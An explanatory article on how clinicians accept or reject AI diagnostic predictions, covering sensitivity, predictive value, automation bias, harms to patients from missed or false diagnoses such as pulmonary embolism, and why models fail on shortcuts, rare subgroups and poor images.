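# When Clinicians Should Reject an AI Diagnosis, and What Is at Stake for Patients

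## What does it mean to accept or reject an AI diagnosis?

An AI diagnostic prediction is a computer model's output for one patient: the name of a disease, a flag on a scan, or a score for how likely a disease is. These models mark suspected fractures on X-rays and bleeding on brain scans, pick out growths during colonoscopy, and raise an alarm when a patient's records suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Usually a clinician (a doctor or another licensed professional who helps make decisions about care) sees the prediction and then decides. Accepting the prediction means deciding as it suggests, and rejecting it means deciding otherwise.

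Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, published between 2015 and October 2025. In 88 of them the task was diagnostic interpretation, and in many of those the clinician kept the final decision. Accepting the AI's output involves different things in different working arrangements. When the model serves as a second reader, the clinician can compare its output with their own reading. In triage, the software reorders a queue of patients or scans, and a clinician accepts its predictions by working down the list. In other arrangements, the model drafts a finding, which the clinician has to check and sign.

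### From a scan to a yes or no

Developers train many diagnostic models on one kind of data to answer one question, or a few. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* gives CT scans, digitised tissue slides and electronic health records as examples of such data. Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026), in *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik* ("AI-assisted ECG diagnosis"), describe models that use the electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. These models can detect a weakened heart muscle, or a tendency towards a rhythm disorder, from patterns in the raw digital signal that a cardiologist often cannot see.

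A clinician using a general language model types in a history and some test results, sometimes adds an image, and gets prose back, perhaps a list of possible diseases with an argument for each. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, a review of AI in ear, nose and throat medicine, contrasts these models with task-specific systems, which developers validate for a narrow diagnostic use; the reliability of a language model can vary from one clinical context to the next. A hospital can look up how a narrow model performed on its single task, but a language model's score on one set of cases is weaker evidence of how well it will answer the next question.

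A narrow model normally produces a number, say 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer or the hospital sets a threshold that turns it into a yes or no. If the threshold is 0.5, a patient at 0.49 gets no flag, while patients at 0.51 and 0.98 get the same one. Lowering the threshold catches more of the sick but also flags more of the healthy, and raising it does the reverse. Haverkamp and colleagues would set it high in general practice, where few patients have the disease and false alarms would otherwise far outnumber real ones, but would favour catching every case in a specialist heart-rhythm centre. A flag therefore partly reflects the developer's or hospital's earlier choice about which errors to accept.

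A score of 0.51 means a 51% chance of disease only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often predictions made with that confidence are right. A model can rank sick patients above healthy ones very well and still give probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Researchers score a model by comparing its predictions with a reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a widely endorsed set of rules for reporting studies of medical tests, defines this as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). It might be a biopsy, for example. *STARD 2015* reserves the term "gold standard" for a method free of error. A reference standard can be wrong, so a prediction counted as a mistake is occasionally correct.

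Two measures follow. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the proportion of people without it whom the model leaves unflagged. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have the disease, and a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
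| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half of the flags are wrong. The healthy group is nine times the size of the sick one, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the healthy produces as many flags as correctly flagging nine tenths of the sick. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, 90 out of 180. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, 810 out of 820, or about 99%.

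The model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, so it is 90% accurate overall. But it is right about only half of the patients it flags and nearly all of those it doesn't. Accuracy was still the most common primary measure in the diagnostic studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, used in 39 of the 73 with quantifiable results.

Predictive value also moves with the prevalence of the disease, meaning how common it is among the people tested:

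positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Haverkamp and colleagues show how prevalence affects the reliability of a positive result, using a real ECG model that predicts atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, from a trace recorded while the heart is beating normally. The model's sensitivity was 79% and its specificity 79.5%. In the study population, where 8.4% had the disorder, 1,000 tests would produce about 66 correct flags and 188 false ones. Among ordinary 50-year-olds, around 0.5% of whom have it, the same number of tests would produce 4 correct flags and 204 false ones. The chance that a flagged patient has the disorder is therefore 26% in the study population but about 2% among ordinary 50-year-olds.

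Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups of patients. Textbook accounts such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treat them as generally stable for a given test, but Bossuyt and colleagues regard it as well established that both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. When a model moves from a university hospital to a village practice, it is safer to assume that they vary.

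Doctors find this arithmetic hard. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, and participants were often confident in their wrong answers. The physicians as a group did not do significantly better than the students, though specialists and senior doctors did better than residents. About 86% of men with prostate cancer test positive on the PSA blood test, and a common mistake is to conclude that a man who tests positive has an 86% chance of cancer. The study's sample was small and the marking was strict, since an open answer had to match the calculated value apart from rounding. The problems also used percentages, which people handle worse than the plain counts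 in the table above.

Even a correct predictive value is only an average over all flagged patients. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 40 of the 180 flagged patients have an old surgical scar that the model tends to mistake for disease, and that 35 of those 40 flags are false. The flag is right 12.5% of the time for patients with a scar and about 61% of the time for the other 140. Patients with scars are edge cases, meaning patients for whom a generally accurate model is likely to be wrong because the case is unusual or the model lacks a relevant fact. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a dangerous version, in which a usually reliable model confidently predicts low cancer risk for a patient unlike those in its training data, and a busy clinician who sees no sign of trouble does not question the prediction.

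Some errors occur outside edge cases. In the example, 55 of the false alarms are for patients with no scar. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn to spot, from random errors, which follow none. Even a skilled clinician can find signs of an error in the prediction itself only if the error is systematic.

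### Four outcomes

A prediction is correct or incorrect, and the clinician follows it or sets it aside.

| Outcome | Prediction | Clinician | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right acceptance | Correct | Follows it | Treats a flagged tumour that is really there |
| Wrong acceptance | Incorrect | Follows it | Sends home a patient whose tumour the model did not flag |
| Right rejection | Incorrect | Sets it aside | Recognises that a flagged shadow is a scar |
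| Wrong rejection | Correct | Sets it aside | Dismisses the flag on a real tumour |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". An override is any decision that differs from the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a study of used-car pricing, therefore divides overrides into corrective and detrimental ones. A hospital that counts overrides without checking what the patients actually had cannot tell which overrides were correct.

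In the worked example, a clinician who follows every prediction would make 100 wrong acceptances, of which 90 are false alarms and 10 are missed patients. A clinician who rejects every flag but accepts the prediction when there is no flag would make 90 right rejections, 90 wrong rejections and 10 wrong acceptances. Both would be right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, but the first would find 90 of the 100 who are ill and the second would find none, which is why all four outcomes need counting.

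Accepting an AI's flag need not mean accepting a diagnosis. Haverkamp and colleagues point out that treatment guidelines require an ECG recording of the atrial fibrillation itself before a doctor starts a patient on blood thinners for it. A positive prediction should lead to longer monitoring. A cardiologist who orders that monitoring has accepted the flag as a reason to investigate, but has left open whether the patient has the disease.

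A clinician can agree with a model without being influenced by it. A radiologist who saw the fracture before the software marked it would have made the same decision without the software. To distinguish agreement from influence, Schemmer and colleagues have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. They discard the cases in which person and model agreed from the start. From the rest, they calculate how often people who began wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who began right reject incorrect advice. In their experiment, online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who saw only the advice rejected incorrect advice 72% of the time but switched to correct advice only 30% of the time. The participants were not clinicians, and we can infer little about medicine from these percentages, but the experiment shows that people who usually resist bad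 advice can still often fail to use good advice.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to use automated cues as a substitute for looking carefully oneself, according to an earlier definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. The idea is older than current AI and comes largely from aviation and healthcare. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) describes two forms it takes in clinical work. In a commission error, the clinician acts on incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because no prompt came.

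In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants wrote prescriptions with software that was supposed to warn them of mistakes. When it failed to warn them, they missed more prescribing errors than people who had no software, which suggests that the lack of a warning itself made them less watchful. When it raised false alerts, some participants acted on them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is apparently strongest when a machine indicates that a case is normal.

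Automation bias is a tendency in the person, so accepting an incorrect AI diagnosis does not prove that a clinician has it. A careful clinician will sometimes accept an incorrect diagnosis because nothing in the case suggested it was wrong.

*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, as the tendency to ignore or reject AI recommendations even when they are correct, and links it to opaque systems, a lost sense of autonomy and social norms. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision software, treats over-trust and systematic dismissal as symmetric failures. The definitions are symmetric, but general scepticism affects the two failures unequally. In the worked example, a clinician who doubts a flag is right half the time, while one who doubts an all-clear is right one time in 82.

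### Deciding before the answer is in

People can tell which of the four outcomes occurred only afterwards. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises this problem with the common definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Nobody can follow that rule at the time of the decision. Under this definition, identical decisions can also be classified differently. In the paper's example, two loan applications have exactly the same details and get the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Accepting the advice was "appropriate" in one case and "inappropriate" in the other, although no one could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person relied on whichever party, human or AI, could be expected to do better, which requires estimating how far to trust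 the model on the case at hand.

A clinician makes that estimate from the prediction, the patient and the notes. The reference standard result comes later, if at all. If the model flags a finding, a biopsy or second scan often follows, and the clinician learns within days or weeks whether the flag was correct. If the model flags nothing and the clinician agrees, there may be no reason to order a biopsy, and the clinician may first learn that the acceptance was wrong when the patient returns with symptoms.

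## What happens to the patient when the doctor decides wrongly?

Wrongly accepting an AI diagnosis and wrongly rejecting one can leave a patient in the same position. A patient with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, goes untreated if the software misses the clot on a scan and the doctor agrees that there is none, or if the software flags the clot and the doctor dismisses the flag. A patient without a clot is given blood thinners, which slow clotting and make bleeding more likely, if the doctor accepts a false flag or rejects a correct negative result.

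### A clot that nobody treats

These clots usually form in the veins of the legs or pelvis and travel to the lungs, where they block blood flow and make the heart work harder. Common signs are breathlessness, chest pain and a racing heart, but some patients have no symptoms and some die suddenly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a study of radiologists working with clot-detecting software in one hospital system, reports that the disease kills an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 Americans a year. The paper puts the usual death rate above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it.

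The often-quoted death rate of 26% to 30% for untreated pulmonary embolism rests on old and weak evidence. *The Mortality of Untreated Pulmonary Embolism in Emergency Department Patients* (Calder, Herbert and Henderson, 2005) traced it to studies from as far back as the 1940s, mostly of hospital inpatients or of people examined after death. Among patients well enough to be up and about, fewer than 5% died when the clot went unnoticed or untreated.

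The way researchers find patients widens the gap between these figures. Autopsy studies count clots in people who have died, while patients whose missed clots are found in a clinic have survived long enough to be diagnosed. *Diagnosis and treatment of pulmonary embolism*, a review, puts mortality at up to 25% without treatment and, with treatment, at about 2% to 8% in the three months after diagnosis. It notes that the real figures could be higher, because patients who die before diagnosis seldom enter clinical studies.

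A trial that left some patients untreated could settle the matter, but no doctor would now run one. Prins and Lensing (2013), in *Derivation of the non-inferiority margin for the evaluation of direct oral anticoagulants*, found only one trial, from 1960, that compared blood thinners with no treatment from the outset. Within three months, 11 of the 19 untreated patients had another clot, compared with none of the 16 treated patients. The trial was tiny and predates CT scanning. Most later trials compared full treatment with a weaker or shorter course. Across all 14 trials in the review, clots recurred in 1.5% of patients on full treatment and 9.2% of the others. The benefit of treatment is therefore well established, but it is unclear how many of today's emergency patients would die after a doctor accepted a false "no clot" diagnosis. For someone who walks in with mild symptoms, the risk of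 death is probably well below 30%.

### Blood thinners for a clot that isn't there

*Bleeding and Recurrence in Patients with Venous Thromboembolism with Changing Anticoagulant Treatment* (Glise Sandblad, Tavoly and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,812 patients without cancer who took blood thinners for clots in the lungs, legs or arms at a Norwegian hospital. Within six months, 3.5% had a major bleed, roughly defined as one that is fatal, affects a critical organ or causes heavy blood loss. Over the whole study, 12% of the major bleeds were fatal, and about a fifth were in the brain.

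Newer drugs may have helped a little. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* recommends them over older drugs such as warfarin, partly because they cause less major bleeding. Among the Norwegian patients diagnosed from 2017 to 2020, 85% of whom took the newer drugs, the six-month rate of major bleeding was 3.1%, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Less serious bleeds that still needed medical attention became more common.

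All of these patients had clots, so they had something to gain from the drugs. Someone who takes them because of a false flag risks bleeding with no benefit. Roughly, 1,000 such people would have about 35 major bleeds in six months, and about 4 of them would die. Some of those bleeds would have happened anyway, so the error itself causes less harm than this. If doctors instead missed the clot in 1,000 people who had one, there would be about 200 avoidable deaths at the older death rates (300 without treatment, less 100 with it). On Calder and colleagues' figure, fewer than 50 would die in total. Missing a clot is probably still deadlier for the individual patient, but by a much smaller margin than in the textbook numbers.

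A false diagnosis can also last. Nearly half of the Norwegian patients from 2017 to 2020 went on blood thinners indefinitely.

### Breathlessness with several possible causes

For a clot, the doctor decides whether to give one treatment, but a patient who arrives struggling for breath may have any of several conditions that need different treatments. Pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, needs antibiotics if it is bacterial. Heart failure, in which a weak heart lets fluid back up into the lungs, needs diuretics to drain the fluid. A flare of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways, needs inhaled drugs to open the airways, often with steroids.

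A doctor who accepts the wrong diagnosis here withholds the drug the patient needs and gives one the patient doesn't. If a model labels heart failure as pneumonia, antibiotics won't clear the fluid from the lungs, and intravenous fluids given for the supposed infection may add to it. If the model instead labels pneumonia as heart failure, diuretics can lower the blood pressure of a feverish patient who is already dehydrated, while the infection spreads. Steroids given for a supposed flare can make the body retain salt and water, which a failing heart tolerates badly.

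Two common practices limit the harm from a wrong decision. Doctors often treat more than one likely cause while they wait for test results, since the conditions can occur together. They also usually keep the patient under observation, so they tend to notice a wrong choice within hours or days, when the patient's breathing doesn't improve.

Neither safeguard works well when the true cause is not on the list. Reda (2015) notes in *Pulmonary Embolism* that an unknown number of lung clots occur in patients who seem to be having a flare of chronic heart or lung disease. If a model suggests a flare and the doctor agrees, every symptom already has an explanation, so the doctor has little reason to order the scan that would find the clot.

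### Cancer, where months pass

Anne Dyson, a 68-year-old woman in Sunderland, England, had been under investigation for lung disease since 2021. In October 2023 a scan showed increased growth, and in March 2024 another CT scan was misread. She was diagnosed with lung cancer that November, when treatment was no longer possible, and died in February 2025, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Warns Sunderland NHS Trust Over ‘Neglect’ After Missed Lung Cancer*. The inquest found that neglect contributed to her death. The coroner worried that radiologists might interpret only limited parts of a scan, which could significantly delay diagnosis and treatment, according to the official report, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Anne Dyson* (2025).

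In the reported case, which did not involve AI, eight months passed between the misread scan and the cancer diagnosis. A doctor who accepts an AI's false "no tumour" result, or dismisses its correct flag, can cause the same kind of delay. The harm depends on the tumour. A slow-growing one may still be curable at the next scan, while a fast-growing one may have spread.

A false alarm usually does less harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that someone may recognise a false positive and correct it without consequence, or it may lead to further scans, a biopsy, a referral or even treatment, and cause anxiety. A biopsy is unpleasant and carries some risk (a needle in the lung can make it collapse), and the patient may wait days or weeks for the result. But a biopsy normally comes before surgery or chemotherapy, so it stops most false alarms from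 leading to cancer treatment.

### What makes the harm larger or smaller

The CT scan is the standard test for lung clots, and there is no equivalent of a biopsy to check it against. Once a radiologist reports a clot, doctors normally start blood thinners without ordering another test to confirm it. If the report is wrong, the patient takes the drugs and no clot appears, so doctor and patient can reasonably conclude that the treatment worked.

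In *Computed tomographic pulmonary angiography and pulmonary embolism*, radiologists reported clots on 66 of 405 scans, and an expert panel later agreed that 5 of those 66 reports were false. Two of the five patients had already had a negative D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clot. That result could have prompted a second look at the scan. The study reports no such clue for the other three, and without the panel their doctors might never have learned of the mistake.

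The severity of the illness matters as much as the type of error. About 5% of patients with pulmonary embolism have failing circulation or a cardiac arrest, according to *An Update on the Management of Acute High-Risk Pulmonary Embolism*. Across 13 publications on such patients, *Incidence of Mortality and Complications in High-Risk Pulmonary Embolism* found that about 30% died within 30 days, even though nearly all the groups were receiving treatment. A delay of a few hours could determine whether these patients survive. A small clot in an otherwise healthy person may dissolve by itself, in which case missing it does no visible harm.

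Doctors also have limited time to correct an error. In *Emergency department diagnosis of pulmonary embolism is associated with significantly reduced mortality*, Jelinek, Ingarfield and colleagues (2009) reported that patients in Perth, Australia, whose blood clot in the lung was found in the emergency department were less likely to die than those diagnosed after admission. The delay may not explain all of that difference, since patients whose clots take longer to find may have other serious illnesses.

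The danger from needless blood thinners is also greatest early in treatment. Among 82,239 treated patients in *Prediction of Major Bleeding in Anticoagulated Patients for Venous Thromboembolism*, 1.4% had a major bleed in the first 30 days, and 0.5% of those still taking the drugs had one in the next two months. If a doctor discovers after a month that there was no clot, the patient has already been through the riskiest part of the treatment. In patients who bleed easily, bleeding can become a greater danger than clots. In *Venous Thromboembolism in Severe Renal Insufficiency*, a study of people with badly failing kidneys, clots killed 2.0% of patients in the first ten days and bleeding killed 0.3%. From day 11 to day 90, bleeding killed 0.7% of the remaining patients and clots killed 0.3%.

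Some harm remains after the doctor corrects the mistake. Stopping a blood thinner does not undo a bleed in the brain. *Acute pulmonary embolism* reports that about half of patients with a lung clot still have symptoms such as breathlessness, chest pain or fatigue more than three months later. That figure covers patients in general, so it does not show how much a missed diagnosis adds.

### Documented cases

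Diagnostic errors of all kinds kill or permanently disable an estimated 795,000 people in the United States each year, according to work by David Newman-Toker and colleagues cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). No comparable figure exists for harm from AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and found that it could not show how often AI harms patients, because reports of harm do not include the number of patients the systems were used on.

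Convincing published accounts of individual cases are also very hard to find. Such an account would need to include what the model predicted, what the clinician decided because of it, what the patient actually had, and what injury followed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, holds the largest collection of reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of them, mainly a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-sugar meter. Two reports were filed as deaths, both of people who used the meter, but neither gave any reason to think the device was responsible.

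One report in the collection may describe a doctor wrongly accepting an AI result. In January 2019, a hospital patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. The patient later developed serious chest pain and needed a CT scan. This sequence alone doesn't establish that a doctor held back treatment because of the negative result, or that earlier treatment would have prevented the pain.

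A Reuters investigation, republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 FDA reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices on the agency's list of AI devices. Only 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, but none mentioned an injury, and Medtronic said its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. The most serious injuries in the article, including two strokes, followed sinus operations with a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are. That system does not diagnose disease, and its owner denies any causal link.

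The cause is often impossible to work out, even for reports that might concern AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and classed 108 as possibly related to AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell whether they were related.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that gives better evidence that clinicians accept harmful advice. Reviewers judged a language model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. This evidence is strong, but it does not show that patients were injured. The reviewers also found 118 consultations in which an existing risk had been fully dealt with. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within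 14 days, and reported no serious adverse events that investigators attributed to the tool.

### Why the harm seldom reaches the record

The FDA's reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a model that misses one sick patient in ten may be working as its developer said it would. Babic and colleagues argue that typical AI problems, such as poor performance on patients unlike those in the training data, do not fit the usual idea of a malfunction. The reports are also incomplete. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report, and about a third had no date.

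Wrong rejections are even less likely to be reported. If the software correctly flagged a tumour and the doctor dismissed the flag, the device worked correctly. American rules recognise user error as a possible factor in a reportable event, but to the patient and the hospital this looks like any other missed cancer unless someone checks what the software had flagged. By then months may have passed, and the developer may have updated the model.

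Coroners also have difficulty establishing whether AI contributed to a patient's death. Hill Dickinson's *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026), a British law firm's guide, says they will probably need expert evidence on how a model's output influenced a decision, and advises hospitals to keep usage logs and version histories. The guide cites no inquest in which AI contributed to a death. Even with complete logs, a coroner would have to judge whether the doctor would have missed the disease without the software, and whether finding it sooner would have saved the patient.

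## Which patients do diagnostic models get wrong, and why?

Developers train a diagnostic model by giving it thousands of past cases, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The model learns whatever features appear with each label, whether or not a doctor would call them signs of disease. It does well on a new patient only if those features still appear with the same disease and the image or record shows them clearly.

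### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that is correlated with a disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from American hospitals. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A separate model correctly identified the hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from both could therefore appear accurate by recognising Mount Sinai's X-rays and giving them all higher scores.

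The results fit that suspicion. Researchers often measure a model by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The model's AUC was 0.931 on a mixture of patients from the two hospitals, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Ranking the mixed patients only by hospital, without looking at their X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

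*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a model may be able to tell hospitals apart without using that information to diagnose. Zech and colleagues tested whether a model used it by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, as on those from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its results improved at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

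DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar fault in models for COVID-19. Developers had often taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to predict the disease. A model built this way lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. When the researchers swapped the small markers that label the left or right side of the body, a marker in the style common among positive images raised the model's estimated odds of COVID-19.

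Ordinary medical care also creates shortcuts. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that if many training images date from after treatment, a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier model with an AUC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, who still need the diagnosis. The gap was much smaller in their own tests of MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and medical text, which scored 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without.

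More recent papers describe other shortcuts that diagnostic models may use. Models that detect a partly collapsed lung can rely on ECG cables in the image, according to *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025). *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes a similar problem with the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. *RoentMod* (2025) argues that models trained to report many diseases at once may use one finding as a substitute for another.

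A clinician can see a drain, a cable or an ink mark and ask whether the prediction would make sense without it. If a model finds no collapsed lung in a breathless patient who has no drain, its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether that finding is right. Other shortcuts are invisible to clinicians. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, a model identified the type of scanner from hip X-rays with an AUC of 1.00, using differences a doctor would have no reason to notice. Someone has to compare a diagnostic model's results across hospitals and machines to find out whether it depends on such differences.

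### Rare subtypes hidden inside a good average

Papillary cancer makes up 85% to 95% of thyroid cancers, while the medullary type accounts for 1% to 3% and the anaplastic type for less than 1%. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that nine in ten cancers are papillary, and that a model detects 95% of those but only 30% of the others. It would detect 88.5% of cancers overall while missing most of the rarer ones. *Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement* reports that 44 of 48 papers on AI diagnosis of thyroid nodules, all from a five-year period, gave results only for all patients together or for the most common subtype, so a doctor could not learn from those 44 whether the models work for medullary cancer.

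Diagnostic models can fail on cases that doctors find easy. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* describes a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists in the same test. But HealthITAnalytics' *AI to Detect Hip Fracture Outperforms Clinicians, But Use May Be Limited* reports that the model was prone to misdiagnosing highly displaced fractures, in which the broken ends have moved well apart. A clinician would normally spot such a break at once, and the model's excellent average performance is no reason to doubt an obvious fracture when the model disagrees.

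Often nobody knows which groups to check. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 47% overall and ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as age, sex, race, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray. Software then sorted the images into 15 groups using the model's predictions and patterns in the images. Sensitivity in these groups ranged from 10% to 98%.

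Part of that range follows from the method. One group consisted almost entirely of patients the model had predicted were ill, so the model caught nearly everyone who was ill (98%) and cleared almost nobody who was healthy (2%). The 10% figure came from a group made up largely of men with a high body-mass index, and it has a wide margin of error. Still, some groups with very different results had similar recorded characteristics, so a clinician treating one of those patients could not have used those characteristics to judge how reliable the model was for that patient.

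In breast screening, the features linked to AI errors are more visible. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models were more likely to miss abnormalities that distort the surrounding tissue. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, the main finding on mammograms that AI scored as high risk but that had no cancer was calcifications (specks of calcium), while true cancers most often appeared as a mass with spiky edges. Radiologists can see all of these features, but *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* found that AI and humans missed similar types of lesion.

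### Patients unlike the training data

Some patients barely appear in the training data. A model trained mostly on photographs of pale skin has little chance to learn what a rash looks like on dark skin, where inflammation may appear brown or purple instead of red. Children's bones have growth plates near their ends, which show up on X-rays as dark lines that a fracture detector can mistake for breaks.

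Models have few examples of rare diseases to learn from. Pedersen and colleagues trained one classifier on 69,122 Spanish X-rays, of which only 248 were labelled as showing a collapsed lung. Its AUC was a respectable 0.875, but its calibration was the worst of the three classifiers in the study, though calibration is hard to measure precisely with so few cases.

A model can perform better on unfamiliar patients in one respect and worse in another. The heart model built by Bissoto and colleagues had a sensitivity of 60% for Black patients, compared with 47% overall, but a specificity of 89%, compared with 94% overall. It detected a larger share of enlarged hearts but also raised false alarms more often. Clinicians therefore need to know whether to be more suspicious of a model's positive or negative results for a group, not just that it is "less accurate."

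Information about how well a model works for different groups of patients is seldom available. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of devices and age groups for fewer than 19%. A doctor treating a child may therefore have no way to look up whether the model works for children.

### Poor or unusual images

Most tests of ultrasound models use images that an expert has already chosen. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) instead asked 20 doctors and medical students in Copenhagen to scan the same five patients. Each operator froze the picture that best showed the nodule, and a program called S-Detect classified the nodule as possibly benign or possibly malignant. The program's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator,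 and averaged 71.3%. The operator's experience made no significant difference, as the program was right in 74.4% of the students' scans and 72.2% of those by the most experienced doctors.

The experiment included only five patients, so each one accounted for 20 percentage points of accuracy. S-Detect classified two of the benign nodules correctly every time, so all the variation in accuracy came from the other three nodules. The 71.3% average is a poor measure of the product because four of the five nodules were benign, and a program that called every nodule benign would have scored 80%. The experiment does show that the same patient can get a different answer when someone else holds the probe.

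The program correctly labeled the one cancer in only 15% of scans, although three experts who scanned the same patient had placed the nodule in the highest-risk category. Operators changed 11 biopsy decisions after seeing the program's answer, seven of them from right to wrong.

Li and Wang note in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) that the choice of view, the pressure on the probe and the focus can all change a model's input. In a test they describe on 100 slides of thyroid cells, a model's AUC was 0.978 on images from a slide scanner but 0.895 on smartphone photographs of the same slides. Training it on images with varied colours raised the smartphone result to 0.960, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

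A model may give an answer even when the image is useless. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. An image classifier that could answer only yes or no reported the disease in question 77% of the time when shown noise and 84% when shown the cat. Gemma-4, a general model that can reply in words, usually refused to answer when shown the cat but refused less than half the time when shown noise.

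Clinicians can often see when an image is blurred, badly framed or taken from the wrong angle, and they can take another. If a second image of the same nodule reverses the prediction, neither prediction is very reliable.

### Facts the model never received

A chest X-ray model normally receives only the X-ray, with no information about the patient's fever, the crackling a doctor hears through a stethoscope, or last week's operation. A shadow may be pneumonia in one patient and an ordinary after-effect of surgery in another, but if the images look alike, the model has to give both patients the same score.

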